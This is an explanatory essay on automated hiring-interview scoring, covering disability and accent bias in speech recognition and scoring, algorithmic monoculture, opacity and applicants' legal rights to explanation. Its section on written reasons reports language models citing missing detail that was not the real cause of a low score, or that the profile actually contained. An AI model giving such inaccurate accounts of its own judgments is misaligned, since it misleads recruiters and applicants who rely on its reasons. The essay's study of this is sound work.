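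Group statistics rarely detect such harm, partly because employers often don't know which applicants are disabled. The four-fifths rule and New York City's audit formula cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not disability. Even when employers know who is disabled, there may be too few disabled applicants to distinguish harm from chance. Suppose ten of an employer's 1,000 applicants stammer and half of all applicants pass. If only two of the ten pass, their impact ratio is about 0.4, but chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in eighteen.

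Combining all disabled applicants makes the group larger but can hide harm to some of them. Suppose the software lowers the scores of one disabled applicant in ten by one standard deviation because of how they speak, and scores the other nine correctly. At a cutoff that half of non-disabled applicants pass, the affected applicants' chance of passing falls from 50% to 16%. The impact ratio for disabled applicants as a whole is still 0.93, and their average score is only 0.1 standard deviations lower. A better test would change one thing at a time, for example by adding long pauses to existing recordings and checking whether the scores fall.

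### When many employers use the same software

An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try another employer, but this helps less if that employer uses the same software. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that such "systemic exclusion" is unfair to the people it affects even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which passes one applicant in five. If the decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten employers use the same score and cutoff, the chance is 80%. Applicants average two passes in both cases, but with a shared score, the same fifth of applicants pass at all ten employers.

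The systems needn't be identical for this to matter. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose that systems which share components, such as training data or an underlying language model, will tend to reject the same people. Switching vendors may therefore not give an applicant a fully independent judgment. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that hiring managers with the same social prejudices mistakenly reject similar people, so human hiring decisions aren't fully independent either.

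In practice, the overlap is far from complete. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) finds, using data from the assessment vendor pymetrics, that very few applicants were assessed by the same underlying model at different employers. Applicants also give new answers in each interview. With HireVue's retest correlation of 0.72, someone who scored in the bottom half once would do so again about 76% of the time. If two recruiters agreed as closely as those in the Monash experiment (0.66), an applicant ranked in the bottom half by one would be ranked there by the other 73% of the time. But the Monash recruiters judged the same recordings, and they would presumably agree less if each heard different answers.

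*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) offers a stronger reply. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without a job as separate judgments would. For example, three employers might have one job each and four applicants between them. If they share a ranking, they hire the top three applicants in turn and one person is left out. Different rankings may change who that person is, but not the number left out. Even with a shared ranking, an applicant rejected by the first employer may be hired by the third, because the stronger applicants have already been hired.

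This reply answers the claim that shared software increases unemployment, but it is weaker against Creel and Hellman's complaint about who is left out. If the software misreads a stammer, an applicant who stammers may come last in every ranking, year after year. The reply also depends on employers working down the list until they fill their jobs. An employer with a fixed cutoff may never go back to the people below it, even after losing its first choices to competitors.

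Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, using either a common algorithm or their own judgment. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's judgment, firms can end up with weaker hires if they all use it, because the second firm repeats the first firm's errors when it uses the same ranking, whereas a separate ranking would add new information.

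*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes another model in which sharing an algorithm can make firms worse off but applicants better off on average. It also notes that firms waste effort when they all interview the same top scorers. An employer therefore has a selfish reason to look further down the ranking, where it may find good applicants whom its competitors' software has also undervalued.

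## Non-native speakers, accents and speech recognition

The four-fifths rule has no category for people who speak English as a second language, although nearly everything that interview software scores depends on how people speak. Suppose Dana learned English as an adult and gives the same answer about the café. Her English could lower her score in three ways. The speech recognition software may transcribe words she didn't say. It may transcribe every word correctly, but the scoring model may give her vocabulary and phrasing less credit than a native speaker's. Or the model may use the recording itself, so the sound of her voice affects her score.

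Each of these problems needs its own fix, because Dana could lose points for her phrasing even with an accurate transcript, or for transcription errors even if the model ignores her voice.

### Word error rate

Word error rate is the usual measure of how far a transcript departs from what someone said. It counts the fewest changes that would turn the correct transcript into the software's version, and divides by the number of words in the correct one:

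word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Dana says, "So we agreed that she'd do her share first and I'd lock up." The software transcribes this as, "So we argued she'd do her share first and I'd look it up." It substituted "argued" for "agreed" and "look" for "lock", deleted "that" and inserted "it". Four errors in 13 words give a word error rate of 31%.

The rate counts all four errors equally, although some change the meaning much more than others. Losing "that" is harmless, but replacing "agreed" with "argued" turns a settled conflict into a quarrel. HireVue's checklist of words would mark "agreed" as absent. A general language model might infer from the closing jobs that Dana meant "lock up", but it would have little evidence that "argued" was wrong.

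Some speech recognition errors may help non-native speakers, because a transcript that omits fillers such as "um" makes a hesitant speaker look more fluent. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites findings that language learners use fillers more than twice as often as native speakers, and that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words.

Transcription errors can also affect how a recruiter who reads the transcript judges the candidate. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that mistakes in automatic subtitles lower people's opinions of both the speaker and the content. An employer that uses software only to produce transcripts therefore hasn't avoided the problem.

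### Error rates by accent

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers (recounted in *TRIDENT*, 2025). The technology has improved a lot since then, but unevenly.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 well-known speech recognition systems, released between 2021 and 2025, on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the variety that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. In a 250-word answer, a gap of 10 points means 25 more wrong words.

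The gap shrank significantly over those four years in only two of the eight sets. Some of the latest systems still had gaps of about 10 points for simple scripted sentences and 20 for unscripted speech, which is closer to an interview answer. Developers may not notice these gaps, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

A newer system can also be much worse than an older one. On one set of recordings of people with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, a 2023 system from Meta had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper. Meta built its system to cover more than a thousand languages, so few interview vendors would have chosen it for English. But a vendor that did switch could have ruined these applicants' transcripts while still getting good results on its American test recordings.

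These figures describe the worst-served speakers. Metzger and colleagues picked the worst of as many as 22 varieties in a set, so the typical non-native speaker presumably faces a smaller gap. The choice of system also matters a great deal. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four companies' error rates for people from the Pacific Northwest of the US:

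| System | White | African American | Mexican American | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's system made fewer errors for every minority group than Google's made for white speakers. An employer that switched from Google's system to Amazon's would therefore get fewer errors for every group, although the error rate for Mexican American speakers would still be nearly twice the rate for white speakers.

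An employer that compares speech recognition errors only between native and non-native speakers could find no gap and miss the group its software serves worst. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) note that most studies find higher error rates for non-native speakers, but some find the opposite. They re-analysed voice commands from 593 people with three older models. Black native speakers had the highest error rates with all three, and non-native speakers had no consistent disadvantage.

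Recording conditions can also hide differences in error rates between accents. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of current dictation systems, messages in mostly South Asian English had about the same error rate as the others. But 16 of those 25 messages had a fan running in the background, so the test can't separate the effect of accent from that of noise.

A proper test also needs enough speakers. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point gap in error rates takes about 35 speakers per group if individuals' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. By the same formula, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 140 per group. Recording the same few people for longer hardly helps, because the differences between individuals remain.

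### From a bad transcript to a score

Transcription errors matter to applicants in automated interviews only if they change the scores. Koenecke argues in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that a biased speech model leads to different outcomes for different people, even though using the same model for everyone seems fair. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, told Axios that its assessments help ensure that candidates are evaluated only on job-related skills. His statement doesn't cover how well the software transcribes people with different accents.

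Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested the link between transcripts and scores directly. They had mock video interviews from two samples, of 1,014 and 414 people, transcribed by one human method and four automatic ones, and trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript. They compared people with English as a second language with other interviewees, people of colour with white people, and men with women.

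The commercial services showed significant bias in nearly all of these comparisons, though the amount varied between services. Yet the interview scores showed no meaningful measurement bias. The models' scores agreed with the original ratings about equally well across groups, and the gaps between groups' average scores hardly changed.

Both results can be true because a score depends on many words. Suppose a non-native speaker's 250-word answer has 25 extra errors, and each one moves the score by 0.02 standard deviations, up or down at random. Most of these changes cancel out, so the score typically shifts by 0.02 × √25, or 0.1 standard deviations. The group's average doesn't change, and the correlation between scores and ratings falls by only about half a percent. If every error lowered the score, the shift would be 0.5 standard deviations, as large as the accent penalty human interviewers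 impose.

Training may also have helped. The researchers trained a separate model on each service's transcripts, so each model could learn to give little weight to words that its service often got wrong. A vendor that trains its model on good transcripts and later switches to a cheaper recognition service would lose this protection.

The finding is good news for vendors with trained models, but it may not extend to every system or every applicant:

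- A language model with a rubric looks for particular facts. If the top level requires an agreed remedy, one wrong word in the right place could cost Dana a level.
- Deleted words may do more harm than substituted ones, because scores often rise with the length of an answer.
- Short answers give errors less chance to cancel out, and technical answers may depend on a few unusual terms.
- As with disabled applicants, a small average effect can hide a large one on the few people whom the software transcribes very badly.

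Hickman and colleagues also treat the original ratings as correct, so their study would miss any accent penalty already in them. The study was first published in October 2024, so the recognition services it used are at least two years old. However, Metzger and colleagues' tests of newer systems give little reason to assume that the gaps have since closed.

### Vocabulary and style

Even a perfect transcript preserves a speaker's word choice, grammar and way of telling a story. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) collected recorded interviews in which 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland answered five general questions. The researchers replaced names and places with placeholders and had two language models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the transcripts from 1 to 5.

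Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower on everything except self-promotion, where only GPT-4o's scores were significantly lower. The table shows each group's median scores from GPT-4o, which Rao and colleagues plot, and the UK group's advantage in a regression that adjusts for several measures of style.

| Quality | India | UK | UK advantage after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.44 |
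| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.83 |

The gap is large. The researchers' test statistic for GPT-4o implies that a randomly chosen Indian transcript would score higher on hireability than a randomly chosen UK one only about 24% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

Rao and colleagues interpret this as a possible preference for Western ways of speaking, but the study design can't separate the effect of speaking style from that of answer quality. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university. Half of the UK participants were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about, which would explain why the gap was largest for storytelling.

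Most of the gap remains after the researchers adjust for style, which they measure by sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and hedging and assertive words. This remaining gap could come from aspects of style that they didn't measure, or from better answers. Transcription errors may also contribute, although a manual check of 30% of the transcripts found that most errors involved names, which the researchers then removed.

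Having both Indian and British recruiters rate the same transcripts would help. Researchers could also rewrite each Indian answer in a British style, without changing its content, and score both versions. If the rewritten answers scored higher, style would be the cause.

The researchers ran one controlled test, in which they gave 50 of the Indian transcripts eight names each, signalling different combinations of gender, caste and region. Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores, and small gender effects disappeared in follow-up comparisons. This is mildly reassuring about caste, but all the names were Indian, so the test can't show whether an applicant with an Indian name would score lower than one with a British name.

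#### Hedging

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) isolate style more successfully. They wrote two answers with the same content to each of 100 interview questions, one with hedges such as "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems", and one without. Seven language models scored both versions on a five-point rubric.

Every model gave the hedged answers lower scores. They averaged 2.61, about 20% below the confident answers' average of 3.28. (The paper's headline figure of 25.6% apparently expresses the gap as a share of the lower score.) The models' explanations also cited missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the content was the same. A recruiter reading that explanation might not realise that phrasing had affected the score.

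Whether this is unfair depends partly on the question. "I think the server had run out of memory" expresses real doubt, and an employer may want to know whether an engineer is sure. In an answer about a conflict at work, "I think she was upset" may just be polite.

Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging mainly as a marker of gender, citing a study in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in interviews and men used 20.3. The difference is less than half a hedge in a 250-word answer, so it could explain only a tiny gap between men's and women's scores. The effect could be larger for people from cultures where confident self-description sounds rude, but their benchmark doesn't test this.

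In Rao and colleagues' natural transcripts, people who hedged more did not score significantly lower. Real speakers use fewer hedges than answers written to include them, and may hedge most when making a careful point. The benchmark shows that these models can penalise hedging, but it probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary applicants.

### The sound of the voice

Some systems score the voice itself, as Aspiring Minds' system did. People speaking a second language often talk more slowly and stress different syllables, so an accent can affect the score even if the developers did not intend to measure it.

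Newer speech models take in audio without transcribing it first. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accent changes these models' replies. The researchers used voice cloning to produce the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations, in six English accents and in male and female voices. Three models gave 2,880 replies in total. The study measured how helpful the models' advice was, and none of the models scored a job interview.

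Another language model rated the replies from their text alone, and its ratings showed no significant overall effect of accent. In direct comparisons, though, replies to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Replies to Eastern European women had the lowest average helpfulness, 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for southern British women. Eighteen human judges also rated replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices less helpful than replies to American voices, and rated replies to Indian voices highest.

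Transcription errors are unlikely to explain all of this. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three models, had word error rates between 5.8% and 8.4% for the six accents, and its lowest rate was for Eastern European voices. (Another model, which sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, reached 116% for Indian voices. Rates can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.) But cloned speech is cleaner than most webcam recordings, so these rates may not hold for real applicants.

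Each accent came from only two speakers, one man and one woman, so the researchers can't fully separate the accent from the individual voice. Giving less specific advice is also very different from giving a lower score. The study is a reason to test interview scoring that uses audio, and its method would suit that test. A vendor could use voice cloning to produce the same interview answer in many voices, with several speakers per accent, and check whether the scores change.

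#### How people judge accents

Human interviewers always hear a candidate's voice, and they mark candidates down for their accents. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, combined 139 results from studies with 4,576 participants. On average, participants rated candidates with a standard accent as more hireable than those with a non-standard accent, by 0.47 standard deviations. Maindidze, Randall and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews*, found almost the same gap, 0.46. Both analyses found a larger penalty for women.

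If scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations means that at a cutoff where half of the standard-accented candidates pass, about 32% of equally good candidates with other accents would pass. At a cutoff where 10% of standard-accented candidates pass, only 4% of those with other accents would.

In both analyses, the penalty did not depend significantly on how comprehensible the candidates were, so neither gives much support to the usual defence of this gap, that accents can make people hard to understand. Maindidze and colleagues found that interviewers' stereotypes about competence strongly predicted the penalty. Spence and colleagues found a larger penalty for jobs that involve a lot of communication, but Maindidze and colleagues found no significant effect of a job's speaking requirements.

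A third meta-analysis, covering 22 studies and 3,615 participants, found no evidence that HR professionals were less biased than other people, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024). Interviewers who spoke non-standard language themselves were no fairer.

One of the better arguments for automated scoring is that software that uses only a transcript can't score an applicant's accent directly. Hickman and colleagues also found that transcription errors added little bias. But HireVue's raters heard the applicants. If accents lowered their ratings, a model trained on those ratings could learn to mark down words and phrases that non-native speakers use more often. Developers could largely prevent this by having people rate accurate written transcripts instead.

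### When language is a fair requirement

The complaint that a score is unfair to non-native speakers rests on three premises:

1. Something about the applicant's language lowered the score.
2. The job doesn't need that feature of language, or not at that level.
3. A score for a job should fall only for something the job needs.

If all three are true, the software has wrongly marked the applicant down.

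Supporting the first premise requires a comparison in which only the language changes, so a lower average score for non-native speakers isn't enough by itself. The hedging benchmark provides such a comparison for hedges, but *Invisible Filters* doesn't provide one for Indian English.

An employer might reject the third premise and argue that any score is fair if it predicts good work. But fluency may predict performance simply because both are correlated with something else, such as education. Scoring fluency then favors fluent applicants who lack the education over hesitant ones who have it. The employer could avoid many of these mistakes by assessing education directly.

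Whether the second premise is true depends on the job and on how language affects the score. It is nearly always true when the effect comes from transcription errors, because customers, colleagues and pupils may understand Dana when the software doesn't, and few jobs require anyone to be intelligible to a particular speech recognition system.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating on the basis of national origin, which an accent often reveals. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court held that an employer may reject someone for an accent only if it materially interferes with the work. The applicant, a Filipino man seeking a clerk's job dealing with the public, lost under that test.

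Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) goes further, stating that hiring software discriminates illegally if it understands people with accents less well. That is probably too simple, because applicants would generally have to show that the tool had an adverse impact on people of their national origin. The employer could then defend the tool as job-related and necessary for the business. A claim would be weak if worse transcripts left the scores unchanged, as in Hickman and colleagues' study.

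Speaking clearly to customers is most of the work in a call-centre job, so the employer can fairly require it. The second premise fails for an applicant whom customers can't understand, but it still holds for one who has a noticeable accent and is easy to understand. A transcript-based interview score is a poor way to tell these two applicants apart because it doesn't directly measure how well human listeners understood them. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with customer service applicants, the employer used a separate language test, which makes it easier to see why an applicant loses points. Hedging should also be treated separately, since "I think I can fix that for you" may be exactly what a customer wants to hear.

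A laboratory technician has to read procedures, label samples and report hazards, but seldom needs polished speech, so the argument that penalizing an accent is unfair is much stronger for this job. In *Carino v. University of Oklahoma* (1984), another appeals court ruled for a Filipino-born supervisor of a dental laboratory because his accent did not interfere with his duties.

People treat accents as evidence about unrelated skills. In *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025) asked people acting as employers to predict workers' test scores after hearing a short clip in an AI voice that either kept the worker's accent or replaced it with a neutral American one. When the accent was audible, participants predicted lower scores for accented workers even on a maths test that needed minimal English. The difference was 0.33 points, or 4.6% of the average score,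 and it didn't match the workers' real results. Participants also offered accented workers 3.5% less for their maths skills, but this pay gap disappeared once they saw an informative signal of the worker's test performance.

A laboratory could therefore reduce the problem by relying more on a practical test and less on the interview. If weak English takes one grade off the communication score alone, the average of five competencies falls by a fifth of a grade. But HireVue's competency scores all draw on language features tuned to communication, so weak English could lower the other four scores too, and leaving out the communication score may not be enough.

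Pupils have to follow a teacher's explanations, so vocabulary, clear structure and intelligible speech are part of the job. A school can fairly expect more precise English from an English teacher than from a maths teacher. It has less reason to reward confident self-promotion, which helps in an interview but doesn't help pupils understand a lesson.

Accent is a harder case for a school because listeners get used to it. Taveras and colleagues cite research showing that even strong accents are often intelligible and that the delays they cause shrink as listeners adapt. Pupils would hear Dana for a year, whereas a recruiter or speech recognition system assesses her on a few minutes of speech. The school could use a trial lesson to check whether pupils can follow her from the start, and a second lesson with the same class to see how quickly they adapt.

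## What makes a score a black box

Suppose an employer rejects Dana after her recorded interview and she wants to know why. Any of four reasons could keep her from getting a useful answer. People call the score a black box in all four cases, but each needs a different remedy.

### Four kinds of opacity

Dana may not know that a score exists. The employer can fix this at almost no cost by telling her before the interview. Illinois employers have had to tell applicants since January 2026 when they use AI in hiring decisions, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's review, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). But the state withdrew its draft rules on what the notice must contain, so the requirement is still vague. Connecticut will require a notice from October 2027, and the firm advises employers to name the tool and explain what personal data it analyses and how. Dana would learn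 from such a notice that there is a score to ask about, but not what her score was.

The vendor may know how its formula works but keep it secret to stop competitors from copying it or applicants from gaming it. Disclosure solves this, and the vendor can limit it to an auditor or judge who must keep the details confidential. Stuart and colleagues published their interviewer's code because they consider commercial systems opaque, but their system runs on GPT-5, whose inner workings OpenAI doesn't publish. They also say that in real use the hiring team would get the log of ratings and reasons, while the applicant wouldn't see the ratings. Open code therefore wouldn't necessarily help Dana.

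The employer may not understand what it bought. A recruiter who sees "composure: 3.1" may not realise that the number predicts a trained rater's grade, or how much it might change if Dana told a different story. She needs a plain account of what the score predicts, how large its errors are and which jobs the vendor has tested it for. Publishing the formula would hardly help her. A vendor that can't provide that account probably hasn't done the research.

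Finally, it may be that nobody can trace how the model reached the number. This is not a problem for a simple weighted formula, because the developers can split any score exactly into the contributions of its features:

score − average score = Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − average xᵢ)

Suppose the word "agreed" has a weight of 0.10 and 30% of applicants use it. Dana's "agreed" then contributes 0.10 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.07 of a grade, to the difference between her score and the average. HireVue could do this for every word on its checklist. The same calculation works for the 768 numbers from RoBERTa, but those numbers have no plain meaning, so the result would explain little. In a large language model, billions of weights together produce the rating, and even the developers can't fully trace how.

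An employer that wants a traceable score can choose a simpler model. Otherwise it can test the system from outside by changing one sentence of the transcript and scoring it again. This shows whether the score depends on that sentence, but not how the system calculates the score.

### What a model's written reasons prove

A language model's rating can be a black box even when the model gives written reasons for it. Those reasons are more text from the same model, and they may not describe what produced the rating.

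*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. The model gives the woman a 74% chance of being more qualified. If her age or sex affected that figure, an explanation that mentioned only her problem solving could be true but would still be incomplete.

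The benchmark on hedging probably produced incomplete explanations of this kind, since the models often blamed missing detail when only the phrasing differed.

#### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons by supplying whatever the model said was missing. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose one option and said it rejected another, a 1921 film, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. It switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, but kept its original choice when the added sentence was irrelevant. In this case, the stated reason seems to have been a real cause of the rejection.

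The results were mixed. In one part of the study, three models answered questions with four options. Across 387 items, there were about 25 cases where only the relevant sentence made a model switch to the rejected option, and about 7 where only the irrelevant one did (an odds ratio of 3.57). There was no significant difference with three other models, or when the original three had six options.

With six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned. Some of the switching may therefore come from editing the named option's profile, whatever the new sentence says.

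In the remaining 355 of the 387 items, the two sentences had the same effect. That doesn't mean all those reasons were false. The models had often already picked the right answer, so a new fact about a wrong option gave them no good reason to switch. More worryingly, about 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's pilot were plainly wrong, because the profile contained what the model had listed as missing.

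These were small models, and the larger ones that hiring software can use may interpret text more accurately. But the test would be easy to apply to interviews. If the software marks Dana down for not saying whether the arrangement lasted, the employer can add a sentence saying it did and rescore the answer several times. If her rating doesn't change, the stated reason was at most part of the explanation.

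#### Genuine quotations

A system can also require the model to support each rating with a quotation and search the transcript to confirm that the applicant said it. In Alsayed's final test on synthetic answers, 608 of 648 judgments on individual criteria had quotations that passed this check. Most of the others didn't need a quotation.

The check catches invented evidence, but it doesn't establish whether real evidence supports the rating. The top level of Dana's rubric requires her to check that the agreed remedy holds. A model might award that level and quote her words "which mostly worked". She did say this, but it doesn't show that she checked. A model could also quote "I was annoyed" as evidence of poor composure and leave out the next part of the sentence, in which she raises the problem calmly.

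Alsayed found that the quotation check made little difference to the recommendations. In the final test it reduced the number that disagreed with the reference judgments from nine to eight, and in an earlier round the number stayed at 26. AI produced most of the reference judgments, so a disagreement doesn't prove that a recommendation was wrong.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI résumé screening, likewise checks whether a model's reasons are consistent with the résumé, without claiming that they reflect the model's internal computation. Consistent reasons are still useful because a recruiter can compare them with the recording and overrule a rating they don't justify, even if she never learns what caused it. They are best treated as an argument for the rating, not as a record of how the model arrived at it.

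### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

One could object to opacity only because it hides errors and discrimination. A stronger claim is that it wrongs Dana even if her score is accurate and the system treats every group fairly. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a version of this in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), arguing that people need explanations to look after their own interests within the institutions that make decisions about them. Applied to interviews, the argument runs roughly as follows:

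1. A person refused something as important as a job should be able to correct mistakes about her, contest the judgment and learn how to do better.
2. She can't do these things without knowing that there was a score and what it was based on.
3. An employer that keeps this from her therefore wrongs her, even if its decision was right.

Each of the three things in the first premise requires different information. To correct a mistake, Dana needs the transcript, where she might find "argued" in place of "agreed". To contest the judgment, she needs the rubric, her rating and someone with the power to change it. To learn, she needs to know what would have raised her score. The argument therefore supports much more disclosure than applicants usually get, but it doesn't rule out complex models, because none of this requires tracing the calculation inside the model.

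An employer could also give some people better explanations than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that rejects two equally qualified applicants. The system tells the applicant with a stereotypically white male name which leadership experience to gain, but tells the applicant with a Black woman's name only that she doesn't meet the requirements. Comparing rejection rates would not reveal this difference because both applicants were rejected.

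#### Human interviewers are opaque too

Recruiters rarely explain a rejection, and when they do, their explanations may be wrong. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason. The Monash recruiters whose first impressions seemed to affect their later scores may also have been unaware of the effect.

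This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban unexplained software scores but accepts unexplained decisions from recruiters. It doesn't justify denying Dana an explanation, because both practices could be wrong. Software also has an advantage that employers seldom use. They can change one sentence in an answer and have the software score it again in seconds, whereas a recruiter would remember the first version.

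#### Disclosure invites gaming

If HireVue published its word weights, coaching firms would teach applicants to say "agreed". This is a serious objection to publishing the weights, but a weaker one to publishing the rubric. An applicant who learns that a good answer includes the other person's reasons may give a better answer. She may also invent those reasons, though a follow-up question could often expose the invention. In the study by Lakhiwal and colleagues, explaining the process reduced exaggeration.

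A score that applicants can raise by adding a few words is a poor measure of teamwork, even before applicants learn how to raise it. Keeping the scoring method secret only delays this, and mainly benefits applicants who can pay for someone else's guesses about how it works.

#### Accuracy may matter more

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often relies on treatments that work for reasons doctors don't understand, and that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than explanation. Most patients would probably choose an accurate diagnosis over a wrong one, even if only the wrong one came with a good explanation.

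The reply is weaker for interviews because the accuracy is so much lower. A correlation of 0.24 with job performance leaves most of the differences between applicants unexplained, so there will be many mistakes to contest. A diagnosis is also meant to help the patient, whereas the score helps the employer choose among applicants, and it can do that well on average while being wrong about Dana. Better prediction would make explanations less necessary for finding mistakes, but it wouldn't help Dana learn what to improve.

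### Rights to know and to contest

#### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. If the employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15 separately entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

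The word "solely" leaves a gap. A vendor can say that it only supplies a score and the employer decides, while the employer can say that a recruiter made the decision and that it doesn't know how the score works. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it.

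The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to an interview score that a recruiter nearly always follows. However, SCHUFA scores people on its own account, whereas an interview vendor often processes recordings on the employer's behalf. In that case, the duties under Article 22 would fall mainly on the employer.

In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the person must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, though explaining how different data would have changed the result may. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court,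 which then weighs the two sides' interests.

For Dana, such an explanation might be that her score would have been 3.9 instead of 3.4 if she had described checking back two weeks later. The employer should get that figure by rescoring the changed answer. If it instead asks a language model why Dana scored 3.4, the reply may not describe what was "actually applied".

Both rulings interpret the current text of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

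#### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, generally allow significant decisions without meaningful human involvement and keep the tighter restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. UK courts may take the two EU rulings into account but don't have to follow them.

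A British employer can therefore reject applicants by interview score more freely than before, provided that it offers a real way to challenge the result. Applicants' protection now comes mainly from the right to contest rather than from the general restriction, but that right is of little use to those who don't know that software rejected them.

#### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

The US has no general federal right to an explanation of a hiring decision, but a 1970 law may provide something close to one. In January 2026, two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a hiring software company whose customers include Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that Eightfold combines applications with data from elsewhere, such as social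 media profiles, to give each applicant a hidden score from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard low scorers before anyone reads their applications. The disputed scores rate how well an applicant's profile matches the job, so the case doesn't directly concern interview answers.

The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so they don't need to prove that the scores are biased. The Act defines a consumer report as information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on such things as a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and helps determine their eligibility for credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply these reports to others.

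If the Act applies, an employer must get the applicant's permission in a separate document before obtaining the report, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The agency must investigate anything she disputes and correct errors. Statutory damages run from $100 to $1,000 per violation, which could add up to a large sum in a class action.

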